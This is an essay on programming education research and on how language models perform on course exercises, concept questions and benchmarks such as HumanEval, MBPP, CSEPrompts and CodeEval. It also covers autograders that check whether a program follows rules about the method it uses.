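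Tracing alone accounted for 39% of the variation in writing and explaining alone for 31%, but together they accounted for only 46%, so they overlap a great deal. Tracing adds 15 points to explaining, and explaining adds 7 to tracing. Venables and colleagues mistook these increments for the whole effect of each skill, so they thought the 50% they found for tracing, among 32 students, was far higher than the earlier result. The comparable earlier figure is 39%, so the two studies agree quite well.

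In the same exam, marks on a writing question about speeding fines accounted for 54% of the variation in marks on the two writing questions about loops. Tracing therefore predicted writing about as well as one kind of writing predicted another. However, the relationship between tracing and writing was nonlinear. Students who did badly at tracing rarely wrote good programs, but among those who got at least four of the nine tracing questions right, tracing accounted for only 23% of the variation in writing. Some skill at tracing seems necessary for writing code, but it is not enough.

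Lister, Fidge and Teague repeated the work with students learning Python in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*. The largest replication, *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* by Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), used four exams and more than 600 Python students. They confirmed that the skills are closely related but could not confirm their order. They compared 151 possible arrangements of the skills with writing at the top. The simplified version of the arrangement proposed by Lopez and colleagues ranked between 9th and 125th, depending on the exam, and the best arrangements for one exam never matched those for another. They conclude that exam scores cannot show which skill to teach first, and that finding out would take an experiment with different teaching orders.

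### Tests built from students' mistakes

The research above relies on ordinary exam questions, which vary from one teacher to the next. Education researchers also build concept inventories, which *Construction and Preliminary Validation of a Dynamic Programming Concept Inventory* (2024) defines as standardised tests, typically multiple-choice, that target common misconceptions. The best-known tests in this style for introductory programming are the Foundational CS1 Assessment (FCS1) and its copy, the Second CS1 Assessment (SCS1).

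*Toward CS1 Content Subscales* (Parker, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Allison Elliott Tew built the FCS1. Tew listed the common topics in textbooks, and a panel of experts checked the list. The test covers nine concepts, from variables to recursion, with three questions on each: one on a definition, one on tracing code and one on completing code. Students first answered the questions in their own words, and Tew used their mistakes to write the wrong answer choices. The final version is in pseudocode, an invented notation that resembles several programming languages.

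In *The FCS1*, Tew and Guzdial (2011) then checked the test's validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. 952 students took the test in pseudocode and a parallel version in the language of their course. They averaged 34% in pseudocode and 49% in the course language. Guessing among five options would give 20%. Part of what beginners know therefore seems tied to the notation they learned, though the two versions used different questions, which may not have been equally hard. Scores on the pseudocode version had a correlation of 0.50 with final exam marks. Thirteen students also thought aloud while they worked. In 83% of their answers, they were right because they understood the concept or wrong because they misunderstood it. In 6%, they were right despite misunderstanding it.

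The SCS1, which researchers can obtain freely, has the same structure with changed details. It is a hard test. On 22 of its 27 questions, fewer than half of the students answered correctly. Xie, Davidson and colleagues analysed 489 students' answers and found that three questions measured something unrelated to the rest and four were too difficult. A single underlying ability explained the answers to the remaining questions well. Parker and colleagues could not reliably split the scores of 547 students by concept or by type of question. The SCS1 also cannot replace a programming exam, since *Exploring the value of student self evaluation in introductory programming* found only a moderate correlation between the two.

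Tracing a loop and completing one are different tasks, but students who can do one can usually do the other, so a teacher can learn a good deal from a few questions.

### One task in five forms

A teacher who wants to separate the skills can ask about the same piece of code in different ways. Running sums work well for this. In the style of HumanEval, the task would look like this:

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
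    """Return a list in which each item is the sum of the
    numbers up to and including that position.
    >>> running_sum([3, 1, 4])
    [3, 4, 8]
    """
```

The solver has to write a working program from a stated purpose, and this is the only form of exercise that leaves the method open. A loop that keeps a running total passes, and so does a program that adds up the list from the beginning for every position, or one that calls `accumulate`, a function in Python's standard library that does the whole job. A pass is therefore weak evidence of which parts of the language the solver understands.

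The second form of exercise requires a particular feature, as in "Write `running_sum` as a generator that produces each sum as soon as it has read the next number." A generator is a function that produces its results one at a time and pauses in between.

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        total += x
        yield total
```

Here the student has to know how `yield` differs from `return`. An ordinary test might turn the results into a list and compare it with `[3, 4, 8]`, but a function that returns a list would also pass. A better test gives the function the endless sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, and asks for three results. The generator gives 1, 3, 6, whereas a function that builds the whole list first never finishes. A program that only calls `accumulate` would also pass this test, so the marker still has to look at the code.

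For a tracing question, the student gets a finished program and works out what it prints:

```python
total = 0
for x in [2, 5, 1]:
    total = total + x
    print(total)
```

The answer is 2, 7, 8. A teacher following the method behind the FCS1 would collect wrong answers from students and use them as options. Choosing "8" would suggest that a student thinks `print` waits until the loop is over, and choosing "2, 5, 1" would suggest that they think each number replaces the total. Tracing tests almost nothing but semantics, since the student writes no code and need not know what running sums are for. It doesn't work if students can run the program. Fowler and colleagues' exams were online and allowed a Python interpreter, so they mostly used reverse tracing, in which the student supplies a missing input that leads to a given output. For example, if the third number were missing and the last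 line printed were 10, the answer would be 3.

A find-the-error question comes with a faulty program and a statement of what it should do:

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
    sums = []
    for x in numbers:
        total = 0
        total += x
        sums.append(total)
    return sums
```

This returns `[3, 1, 4]` for `[3, 1, 4]` because the total resets to zero on every pass. The student has to compare the intended behaviour with the actual behaviour and find the line that makes them differ. A good follow-up is to ask for an input on which the faulty program gives the right answer, such as a list with one number. Finding errors is hard. Students in Lopez and colleagues' study averaged 66% for spotting syntax errors, but only 25% for explaining why two programs that compiled sometimes crashed.

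The last form hides the purpose, and the student has to explain it in plain English:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    c = []
    for d in a:
        b += d
        c.append(b)
    return c
```

A student asked to explain a function might write, "It sets `b` to 0, makes an empty list, then goes through `a`." This is correct but only describes the lines, whereas "It returns the running sums of a list" describes what they achieve. Venables and colleagues gave three points for the first kind of answer and four for the second. A student can trace the function perfectly and still not see what it is for, and only a question that asks for an explanation shows this.

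### Evidence about a student and about a model

When a first-year student writes `running_sum` unaided, the teacher can conclude more than that the program works, because the teacher knows what the course has covered and roughly how many such programs the student has seen. Students who write loops well can nearly always trace simple ones, so a correct program is also some evidence of other skills, such as tracing code. This inference requires only that the skills go together in people who learned to program in the usual way, not that they develop in one fixed order, which Fowler and colleagues could not establish.

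The conclusion is weaker if the student has already seen the answer. Tew and Guzdial kept the FCS1 questions private, partly because leaked questions would spoil the test. But having seen a similar exercise helps beginners less than one might expect. One of the two writing questions in Lopez and colleagues' exam closely resembled an exercise from the month before, and the average mark on it was 29%.

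A language model's training data contains many similar exercises. Riddell and colleagues found about a fifth of MBPP's reference solutions in a single public collection of training code, and running sums are at least as common as most of those. A model could write the loop because it appeared thousands of times in training, even if the model couldn't work out what the loop does on a new list. The evidence linking writing code to tracing it comes from studies of students, which don't show that the link holds for a system trained so differently. It might hold, but researchers have to test models on tracing to find out.

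Someone who only needs the running sums can use any correct program, but where the program came from matters when people use scores on small exercises to judge what the model understands. Changing the exercise helps a little. For example, if the total has to go back to zero whenever it passes 10, a remembered solution no longer works as it stands.

### Course tasks that would fit in MBPP

Some course exercises are the same kind of task as those in the benchmarks and demand no deeper knowledge of a language. In the code-writing questions of Fowler and colleagues' exams, students wrote small Python functions, such as one that sums a list, which could easily appear in MBPP. In Lopez and colleagues' exam, the question that resembled an earlier exercise was to build a "hip hop name" by joining the letters DJ, a pet's name and parts of two other names, with a list of useful string methods supplied.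 Apart from being in Java, it could be a HumanEval problem.

Raihan and colleagues claim that educational tasks test syntax and semantics in a way that the benchmarks do not. This claim fits tracing questions and exercises that require particular features better than it fits `capital_indexes`, where a student can use any method that gives the right list.

Courses, though, rarely rely on such tasks alone. In the final exam that Vadaparty and colleagues describe, a part worth 70% of the marks included questions on tracing, explaining, testing and debugging code. In Lopez and colleagues' exam, writing code carried 12 of the 100 marks, and HumanEval and MBPP have no tasks like those that carried the other 88.

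## Do models score differently on course exercises?

In 2021, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues tested Codex on past exam problems from an introductory programming course. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025) reports that Codex solved around 80% of them, which would have placed it in the top quarter of the class.

Codex scored much lower on HumanEval, at 28.8% with a single attempt, but the two results are comparable only if the number of attempts was the same.

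### Exercises from a whole degree

*Tackling Students' Coding Assignments with LLMs* (Dingle and Kruliš, 2024) used a much larger set, 559 exercises in ten programming languages from Charles University in Prague. Dingle and Kruliš selected them from the nearly 2,000 exercises in the university's autograder. They kept those that at least one student had solved completely in the past two years and that made sense without links to other pages, and they removed duplicates. The exercises cover 17 courses, from the first semester to the start of the master's programme. Half are in Python, and the rest include C#, C++, Prolog and Haskell.

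The autograder marked the models' programs with the teachers' tests, as it does for students. It gave partial credit, so a program that passed 7 of 10 equally weighted tests scored 0.7.

| Model | Exercises solved at one attempt | Average score at one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 0.34 |
| Codey (Google) | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| Code Llama | 5.0% | 0.11 |

An earlier version of GPT-4 had solved 88.4% of HumanEval, 50 points more. Much of that gap comes from the later courses. With partial credit and the best of five attempts counted for each exercise, GPT-4's average score was 0.86 in the first semester, below 0.5 by the fourth, and below 0.2 at master's level. Because of this scoring, the 0.86 is not comparable with a HumanEval score.

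GPT-4 solved 55% of all the exercises when given five attempts at each. If every attempt at every exercise had the same 38.5% chance of success, five independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.615^5, or 91%. So the exercises must vary a lot in how hard they are for GPT-4. It could solve some of them on almost any attempt, and it failed all five attempts on 45% of them.

Program length was one of the differences. At least three quarters of each model's successful programs had fewer than 50 lines, and the longest reference solution in MBPP has 50. In the first semester, GPT-4's failures were mostly wrong outputs. In later courses, especially those in C++, its programs often failed to compile, or it solved only a simplified version of the task, with a note that it had done so. Some failures had little to do with programming, because Dingle and Kruliš left out the exercises' images, which the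 models could not read.

Dingle and Kruliš did not run a benchmark alongside their exercises, so comparing their results with HumanEval requires scores from other experiments. Raihan and colleagues ran the same models on both exercises and a benchmark.

### Website exercises and course exercises

The 2024 and 2025 versions of CSEPrompts contain the same 219 programming prompts, 118 from five practice websites (CodingBat, LearnPython, Edabit, Python Principles and HackerRank) and 101 from online courses by Harvard, the University of Michigan and Georgia Tech. The 2025 version increased the number of multiple-choice questions from 50 to 100 and tested newer models. These were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Of the open models, Llama 3 and Mistral are general models, while MagiCoder, WizardCoder, Code Llama and StarCoder specialise in code.

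Raihan and colleagues report GPT-4o's pass@1 on each of the four sets. They also ranked the sets for each of the eight models, from 1 (lowest score) to 4 (highest), and added up the ranks across models. A higher sum means an easier set.

| Set, as labelled by Raihan and colleagues | GPT-4o, pass@1 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.3% | 18 |
| MBPP | 87.3% | 23 |
| CSEPrompts – MOOCs | 93.2% | 30 |
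| CSEPrompts – Academic | 83.2% | 9 |

The 93.2% score is almost certainly for the website exercises, even though MOOC stands for massive open online course. With one program per exercise, a score has to be a whole number of exercises divided by the size of the set. A score of 93.2% matches 110 of the 118 website exercises, whereas the closest possible score on the 101 course exercises is 93.1%. Similarly, 83.2% matches 84 of the 101 course exercises, and the closest possible score on the 118 website exercises is 83.1%. Raihan and colleagues also write that all the models did better on the website prompts.

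The label seems to have misled the paper's own authors. They conclude that models do better on MOOC prompts than on traditional benchmarks, and then that academic MOOC prompts are harder than those from websites. With the labels corrected, the models scored higher on the website exercises than on HumanEval and MBPP, and lower on the course exercises.

Raihan and colleagues also describe CSEPrompts as between HumanEval and MBPP in difficulty, but this is true only when its two halves are combined. GPT-4o solved 194 of the 219 exercises (88.6%), which is between its scores on the two benchmarks, while its score on each half is outside that range.

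### How firm is the gap?

The lowest possible sum of ranks for eight models is 8. The course exercises have 9, so they must have been the hardest set for seven models and the second hardest for the eighth. Raihan and colleagues checked whether such a pattern could arise by chance with the Friedman test, which uses only the ranks. For n models and k sets with rank sums R, the statistic is

χ² = 12 / (nk(k + 1)) × ΣR² − 3n(k + 1)

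With n = 8 and k = 4, this gives 12/160 × (18² + 23² + 30² + 9²) − 120, or 17.55. If the sets were equally hard, a value above 11.3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

GPT-4o's scores alone give a less certain picture. The gap between 90.3% on HumanEval and 83.2% on the course exercises is 7.1 points, and its standard error is

√(0.903 × 0.097 / 164 + 0.832 × 0.168 / 101) = 0.044

or 4.4 points. The gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors wide, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 95% level. The 10-point gap between the website and the course exercises is 2.3 standard errors wide and does pass.

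These two calculations are consistent because they treat the exercises differently. The Friedman test takes the exercises as given and shows that models of this kind score lower on some sets than on others. The standard error treats the exercises as a sample and is used to judge whether the gap would persist with new exercises from the same sources. For HumanEval against courses, 101 exercises are too few to be sure that it would.

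Agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a badly worded exercise or a faulty test will make all of them fail. GPT-4o failed 17 of the 101 course exercises. If eight of those 17 were defective, its score on the remaining 93 exercises would be 90.3%, the same as on HumanEval. Eight defective exercises out of 101 would not be unusual, given how many faults turned up in MBPP and HumanEval. But fixing the faults in HumanEval might raise GPT-4o's score there as well.

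### Why the course exercises might be harder

Raihan and colleagues suggest that academic tasks demand a deeper grasp of theory. The course exercises that they print don't look theoretical. One asks for a program that reads a greeting from the user and prints $0 if it starts with "hello", $20 if it starts with another word beginning with "h", and $100 otherwise. The program has to ignore capital letters and any spaces at the start:

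```python
greeting = input("Greeting: ").strip().lower()
if greeting.startswith("hello"):
    print("$0")
elif greeting.startswith("h"):
    print("$20")
else:
    print("$100")
```

Apart from reading the user's input, everything in the greeting exercise could appear in a HumanEval problem. The website exercises include finding the determinant of a matrix, which needs more theory than the greeting.

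The greeting exercise has more details to get wrong than `capital_indexes`. A program without `strip` would fail any test whose input starts with a space, and one that checks for "h" before "hello" would charge $20 for every "hello". The exercise also requires a complete program that interacts with a user, whereas `capital_indexes` requires a function. If a model put the same logic into a function and never called it, the program would print nothing and fail every test.

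Course prompts are also more than five times as long as website prompts on average, and a longer prompt usually means more conditions. The longest website prompt has 101 tokens and the shortest course prompt has 17, so Raihan and colleagues could have compared exercises of similar length from both sources, but they did not. If the gap disappeared in such a comparison, the origin of the exercises would not matter.

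The team excluded exercises that involve files or the command line because it considered models unreliable at them. Students have to learn to handle files, so the scores probably overstate how well models would do on the full courses. The team also seems to have applied its selection rules inconsistently. The rules exclude libraries outside standard Python, yet two of the three failed programs that the paper prints use NumPy, a separate library for numerical work.

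All the sources are public too. Forum users had posted `capital_indexes` with attempted solutions by 2021. If models have seen answers to both kinds of exercise, both scores are too high, and the website score may be more inflated because one-line answers appear in training data even by coincidence. This could explain part of the 10-point gap even if the course exercises are no harder to solve.

A count of error types might have separated these explanations. Raihan and colleagues report error types as percentages for each model and setting, and conclude that errors are generally more common on academic tasks. But the percentages cannot be shares of the exercises. Mistral's errors add up to 92% on the website exercises and only 30% on the course exercises, although it solved an average of 35% of the problems across the four sets. Some entries are as low as 0.25%, which is less than one exercise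 in 101. Until it is clear what the percentages are based on, they can't be used to explain why the course exercises were harder.

### The order of the models

The four sets rank the models in almost the same order, which matters more than the absolute scores to a university or company choosing between models. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It equals the Friedman statistic, this time calculated over the models, divided by the number of sets times one less than the number of models. Here that is 26.67 / (4 × 7), or 0.95. Mistral came last on three sets. GPT-4o came first on all four, so choosing the model with the highest HumanEval score would also have given the best one for the course exercises.

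This agreement is partly due to the models' wide range of average scores, from 35% to 88.5%. Almost any programming test would put models that far apart in the same order. The order is more likely to vary between sets of exercises when models have similar ability. WizardCoder, MagiCoder and GPT-3.5 average 73%, 75% and 77%, and their rank sums show that they did not finish in the same order every time.

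### Multiple-choice questions

The models' ranking changes a great deal on the 100 multiple-choice questions, which come from online courses by Georgia Tech and Meta. One question is what `print(float(5))` displays, with the options 5, 5.0, None and Error.

| Model | Type | Average on the four coding sets | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 88.5% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | General | 77.3% | 54% |
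| MagiCoder | Code | 75.1% | 17% |
| WizardCoder | Code | 73.0% | 8% |
| Code Llama | Code | 65.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | General | 45.5% | 52% |
| StarCoder | Code | 41.0% | 6% |
| Mistral | General | 35.4% | 36% |

The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.52, but it falls to −0.14 without the two OpenAI models. Among the open models, those that were better at writing code did not tend to score higher on the questions.

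Raihan and colleagues see this as a sign that models can generate code without understanding programming concepts. They also suggest that the code models may not be used to multiple-choice prompts. The scores fit the second explanation better. Raihan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the questions have 5 to 10 options, although the ones they print have three or four. Picking one option at random would score 20% with five options and 10% with ten, but StarCoder scored 6% and WizardCoder 8%. A model that knew no Python but answered in the right form could do as well or better. The prompt does allow for several correct answers, so a model that habitually chose too many options would score below chance.

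Comparison with the 2024 results makes a lack of knowledge an even less likely explanation. GPT-3.5 scored 54% in both years and Mistral went from 34% to 36%, so the questions apparently did not get harder. Yet Code Llama fell from 30% to 10%, StarCoder from 22% to 6% and WizardCoder from 16% to 8%. The newer Code Llama had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so it is unlikely to have known only a third as much Python. A better explanation is a change in how these models worded their replies or in how the team turned the replies into answers. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the options would help check this, because they don't depend on the wording of a reply.

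The results for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are better evidence that the questions test something the coding problems don't, since both models follow instructions well. GPT-4o missed 24 of the 100 questions but only 11.5% of the coding problems on average, and the gap for GPT-3.5 was twice as large.

### A benchmark arranged like a syllabus

Unlike CSEPrompts, *CodeEval* labels what each exercise demands. Brahman and Mahoor, who published it in January 2026, wrote its 602 Python problems by hand and sorted them into 24 topics and into three levels based on how advanced the required language features are. Of these problems, 374 ask for a function and 228 for a class. They distribute the problems through an archive link instead of GitHub to keep them out of training data.

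*CodeEval* has only 2.4 tests per problem on average, but a test can include set-up code. One problem is to write `running_sum` as a generator. Two of its three tests would also accept a function that returns an ordinary list. The third calls `next` on the result for an empty list and expects `StopIteration`, which a list would not raise. The function that returns a list would still score two thirds of a point, because *CodeEval* gives partial credit. *CodeEval* scores are therefore higher than pass@1 would be.

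Fifteen models took the test. These are the scores of six, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 ± 3.5 | 94.7 ± 2.4 | 82.8 ± 4.8 |
| o3-mini | 92.1 ± 3.8 | 93.3 ± 2.8 | 82.7 ± 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 91.5 ± 3.1 | 76.0 ± 5.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.4 ± 3.2 | 84.0 ± 4.2 | 73.5 ± 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1 ± 4.7 | 83.1 ± 4.2 | 69.9 ± 6.0 |
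| Qwen3-4B | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 77.5 ± 4.7 | 58.9 ± 6.4 |

On beginner tasks, 13 of the 15 models scored between 89.1% and 94.4%. The gap between the best and worst of them is about 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, is hard to tell apart from Claude Sonnet 4 on these tasks. On advanced tasks, the same 13 models scored between 58.9% and 82.8%. So easy course-style problems, like those in HumanEval, don't distinguish well between models.

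Brahman and Mahoor based the levels on their own judgement and support them with the models' scores, not with results from students. The scores drop clearly from intermediate to advanced but do not differ significantly between beginner and intermediate (p = 0.067).

The scores by topic are more informative than the scores by level. GPT-4.1 scored 100% on sorting and slicing, 97.5% on file formats, 95.6% on web requests and 94.6% on generators and iterators. It scored 81.2% on operator overloading (defining what symbols such as `+` do for a new class), 78.8% on design patterns and 73.9% on concurrency. The reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP do not use files, networking, generators or concurrency, but of these four, GPT-4.1 had serious trouble only with concurrency, so a strong model can still do well on a feature that the benchmarks leave out.

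*CodeEval* offers some evidence on whether the low scores in the knowledge-unit study by Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues only reflect how that team produced its tasks. The same two people wrote all of *CodeEval*, including the topics that models find easy, and all 15 models scored lower on concurrency than they did overall. The size of the drop is uncertain because there are only 22 concurrency problems, which gives GPT-4.1 an interval of ±16.6 points, but the direction is consistent across models.

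The 13 better models also scored lower on classes than on functions, by 2 to 14 points. Command R+, a model from Cohere, scored 50.2% on classes and 3.3% on functions. Classes are largely made of functions, so a model that can write classes can write functions, and the 3.3% must come from the form of its replies.

*CodeEval* reports inconsistent error rates for GPT-4.1. The overall rate is 6.0%, but the rates are 12.8% on functions and 14.5% on classes, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The breakdown by level also implies an overall rate of about 13.5%. If an error means a problem with at least one failed test, that rate would put GPT-4.1's pass@1 at around 86%, compared with its partial-credit score of 90.5%.

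### A real course in 2026

*CodeEval* has no students, so its scores don't show how a model would do in a course. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five chatbots the assessments of a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The course has two programming tests, in which students write a complete program with several classes, and a final exam made up mostly of short questions. The tests and exam count for nearly 64% of the grade. The study leaves out the homework, group projects and other coursework that make up the rest.

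The chatbots received the tasks in Estonian without further instructions, and only their first replies counted. The course instructor marked these replies using the same scheme as for students' work. Each chatbot took three versions of each programming test and answered ten questions from each set in the exam's question bank.

| | Test 1 (out of 16) | Test 2 (out of 16) | Exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
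| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15 | 31.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.5 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16 | 29.49 |
| Students' average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.9 |

The two low scores are misleading. Two of the 30 programs got zero because they did not compile. Copilot's had too many quotation marks in a row, and Claude's lacked an import statement. The other 28 all scored at least 15 out of 16. Lepp and Kaimre estimate that with these errors corrected, Copilot's program would have scored 15 and Claude's 16.

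Scores on the same tasks had risen quickly. A year earlier, ChatGPT had averaged 12.13 on the second test and 23.82 on the exam, which put it in the bottom quarter of the students. Its 2026 exam score was in the top quarter, though none of the chatbots reached the top 10%.

The chatbots lost more marks on the exam than on the programs, apart from the two programs that did not compile. Many of the mistakes were about interfaces, which in Java are lists of methods that a class must provide. All five chatbots wrongly said that an interface cannot contain constants, and four wrongly said that a class has to implement an interface if it has a method with the same name as one of the interface's methods. Yet the first programming test asked for a class that implements an interface, and most of the programs got full or nearly full marks. On CSEPrompts, GPT-4o also did better at writing programs than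 at answering questions about them.

The only questions that earned no marks involved images. The chatbots had to match a piece of code to a picture of what it draws, and they often described the expected picture correctly but chose the wrong one. Students probably have different strengths and weaknesses from the chatbots, so a chatbot and a student who both score 31 may not have the same knowledge.

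### Larger assignments and more than one attempt

Other results from 2026 are less detailed. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, reports that language models can complete most assignments in an introductory AI course, and redesigned the course to require AI and drop exams. The paper is a teacher's account of one course and gives no scores. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by McDanel and Novak, who gave three models six complete assignments from a collection that computing teachers share. The models struggled with visual elements, as the chatbots in Tartu did, and with the skills needed to deploy and run software. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) also gives models whole homework assignments at once, which are harder than the single tasks in most evaluations.

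Almost all the scores in this comparison come from models that wrote a program without running it. Students and coding agents rarely work that way. An agent can compile a program, read the error message and try again. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) therefore advises courses not to compare students with a single AI attempt if the students can use AI that revises its work in a loop. The AI should have the same feedback as the students.

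In Tartu, students had 105 minutes for each programming test and had to test and debug their own programs, while the chatbots had only one reply. An agent with access to a compiler would probably have fixed both of the programs that scored zero, because compiling immediately reveals a missing import or a stray quotation mark.

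## What happens when an exercise says how the program must be written?

Neither a compiler nor a set of unit tests reveals that a program gets the right answers by a forbidden method. Suppose an exercise reads, "Write a recursive function that adds up the digits of a whole number from 0 upwards. Do not use loops or strings." Here is one answer:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n))
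```

For 1234 it returns 10, and it passes any test that only compares outputs. It still fails the exercise, because it turns the number into a string, loops over the characters and never calls itself. The teacher wanted something like this:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    if n < 10:
        return n
    return n % 10 + digit_sum(n // 10)
```

Some exercises require the solver to use or avoid a language feature or method, such as recursion. These rules let teachers verify that students understand a particular concept or an algorithm from the course, as *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* explains. Some MBPP problems also name a method. One asks for the squares of a list's items using a lambda function (a short function without a name), but the tests compare only outputs, so a solution without a lambda can still pass.

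A rule can also be narrower than "use recursion". The function above still has to add `n % 10` after the inner call returns, so the computer must keep every unfinished call in memory. In a tail-recursive function, the recursive call is the last step:

```python
def digit_sum(n, total=0):
    if n < 10:
        return total + n
    return digit_sum(n // 10, total + n % 10)
```

An exercise may require a tail-recursive function, in which the recursive call is the last step. This makes no practical difference in Python, but languages such as OCaml can discard each call as soon as the next one starts. Tail-recursive and other recursive versions give the same answers, so ordinary tests cannot show whether a student has followed the instruction "tail-recursive only".

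### How a grader can check the method

The crudest way to check how a program is written is to search its text. *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (Croft and England, 2019) describes a Python exam question that asks for the average length of the words in a list, using a `for` loop. Three of the ten marks are for the loop. The grader searches for "for", "while" and "map" with spaces around them, and counts how often the function's name occurs to detect recursion.

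A student who writes the loop correctly but forgets to return the result gets four marks. A student who hard-codes the three visible answers and adds a pointless loop gets six. Croft and England accept this, since anyone who can write the pointless loop has shown some knowledge of loops. But their search would also seem to give full marks to a program without a loop statement:

```python
def avgWordLength(words):
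    return sum(len(w) for w in words) / len(words)
```

The " for " here belongs to a generator expression, a compact notation that does the looping inside `sum`. To tell the two apart, a grader can parse the program into a syntax tree, in which loops, function calls and other parts are separate nodes. *Autograder+* (2025) uses such a tree to count loops and to look for forbidden libraries, all without running the program. A check for the digits exercise takes a few lines:

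```python
import ast

def obeys_rules(source):
    nodes = list(ast.walk(ast.parse(source)))
    calls = [n.func.id for n in nodes
             if isinstance(n, ast.Call) and isinstance(n.func, ast.Name)]
    loops = [n for n in nodes
             if isinstance(n, (ast.For, ast.While, ast.comprehension))]
    return "digit_sum" in calls and "str" not in calls and not loops
```

It accepts both recursive versions and rejects the one-line answer. To insist on tail recursion, it would also have to check that the recursive call stands alone after `return`. A determined student can still get past it:

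```python
def digit_sum(n):
    if n < 0:
        return digit_sum(-n)
    return sum(map(int, f"{n}"))
```

The function contains a call to itself, but that call never runs on the numbers in the exercise. The last line makes a string without using `str` and loops without using `for`. Counting the calls at run time would show that the function avoids recursion, because the intended solution calls itself three times on 1234 and this one never does.

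Challen and Nordick's autograder also records which Java classes the teacher's solution uses when it runs, so the teacher does not have to list every forbidden one. It caps a submission's complexity well below the number of test inputs, which rules out a program that simply lists the answers.

Some rules are too vague for any of these methods, such as a requirement to use the idea from last week's lecture. *ITAS* (2026), a tutoring system for a quantum computing course, uses a language model to judge whether a program's approach is acceptable. The grader checks the approach as well as the output because different quantum programs can produce identical measurement statistics. Most courses still rely on people for such judgements, and people are inconsistent. At UNSW Canberra, students on one first-year course submit almost 600 notebooks a semester, and *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming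 Courses* (2026) reports that tutors apply the marking criteria unevenly. The paper's remedy is to have a model judge each criterion separately. This may make the marks more uniform, but a model can also repeat the same mistake across all the notebooks.

### An OCaml course marked by hand

In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Yihan Zhang, Brigitte Pientka and Xujie Si (2026) had people check whether models followed an exercise's rules about how to write the program. The 53 tasks come from ten homework assignments in a second-year OCaml course at McGill University, and range from simple recursion to a type checker for a small language. OCaml programmers mostly combine functions instead of changing variables step by step. Nine models each received whole assignments, as a student might paste them in, and answered each assignment five times.

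An autograder tested the programs, then two experienced teaching assistants read them, looking for functions that should have been tail-recursive, library functions the homework had banned, and inefficient algorithms. They marked with a rubric, a table that describes each level of performance on each criterion. Correctness came first, then algorithm design, then readability, and a program that did not compile got zero on all three. Readability meant only that the answer contained nothing beyond the requested code, not that a beginner could follow it. To reach the top level, Mastery, a program had to pass every test and follow the instructions about method.

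The study also covers repairing programs and answering conceptual questions. The table gives the percentage of answers at the top level for four of the nine models.

| Model | Homework | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logical errors | Concept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3 | 78.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
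| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 37.6 | 16.8 |

Even the best models broke explicit rules on the homework. GPT-4o used higher-order functions, which take other functions as arguments, where an assignment forbade them. Where another assignment required them, o3-mini wrote unnecessary helper functions instead. The rubric does not show how common this was because it groups programs that broke a rule with programs that gave wrong outputs. Both are among the 18.5% of GPT-4o's answers that compiled but fell short of the top level. The lowest-rated of these answers typically contained logical errors, missed the specification or failed most tests, so rule-breaking alone probably explains only a small part of the 18.5%.

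Zhang, Pientka and Si contrast these scores with those on HumanEval and MBPP, where top models exceed 90%. They point out that the comparison is rough, because their marking is stricter, their prompts contain several tasks at once and models see far less OCaml than Python in training. The language and the size of the prompts probably matter a great deal, since 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers did not compile. BURST, a specialised program for generating OCaml functions, solved only 11.3% of the tasks, although it received them one function at a time.

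For the repair tests, the team used 150 faulty programs by students in the course, 50 each with syntax, type and logical errors. A type error is a mismatch such as adding a number to a piece of text, which OCaml detects before it runs the program. The models received the compiler's message along with each syntax or type error. The models did better on the repairs than on the homework, and the smaller models improved most. However, each faulty program was a single function, while one homework assignment had 13 tasks. For the logical errors, the models received the exercise itself, so they could have written a new solution without finding the student's mistake.

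The 50 concept questions came from exams and exam preparation, on topics such as the scope of variables, proofs by induction and the types of expressions. Students answer them without a compiler. GPT-4o reached the top level on 58.4% of the questions, but the grades partly reflected brevity. When asked for a tail-recursive program, some models added a long explanation and a second version that was not tail-recursive, and the markers lowered the grade even though the main answer was right. The models often made mistakes about scope, for example when a new variable has the same name as an earlier one. On the advanced questions, they could get the intermediate steps right and still combine them into a wrong answer.

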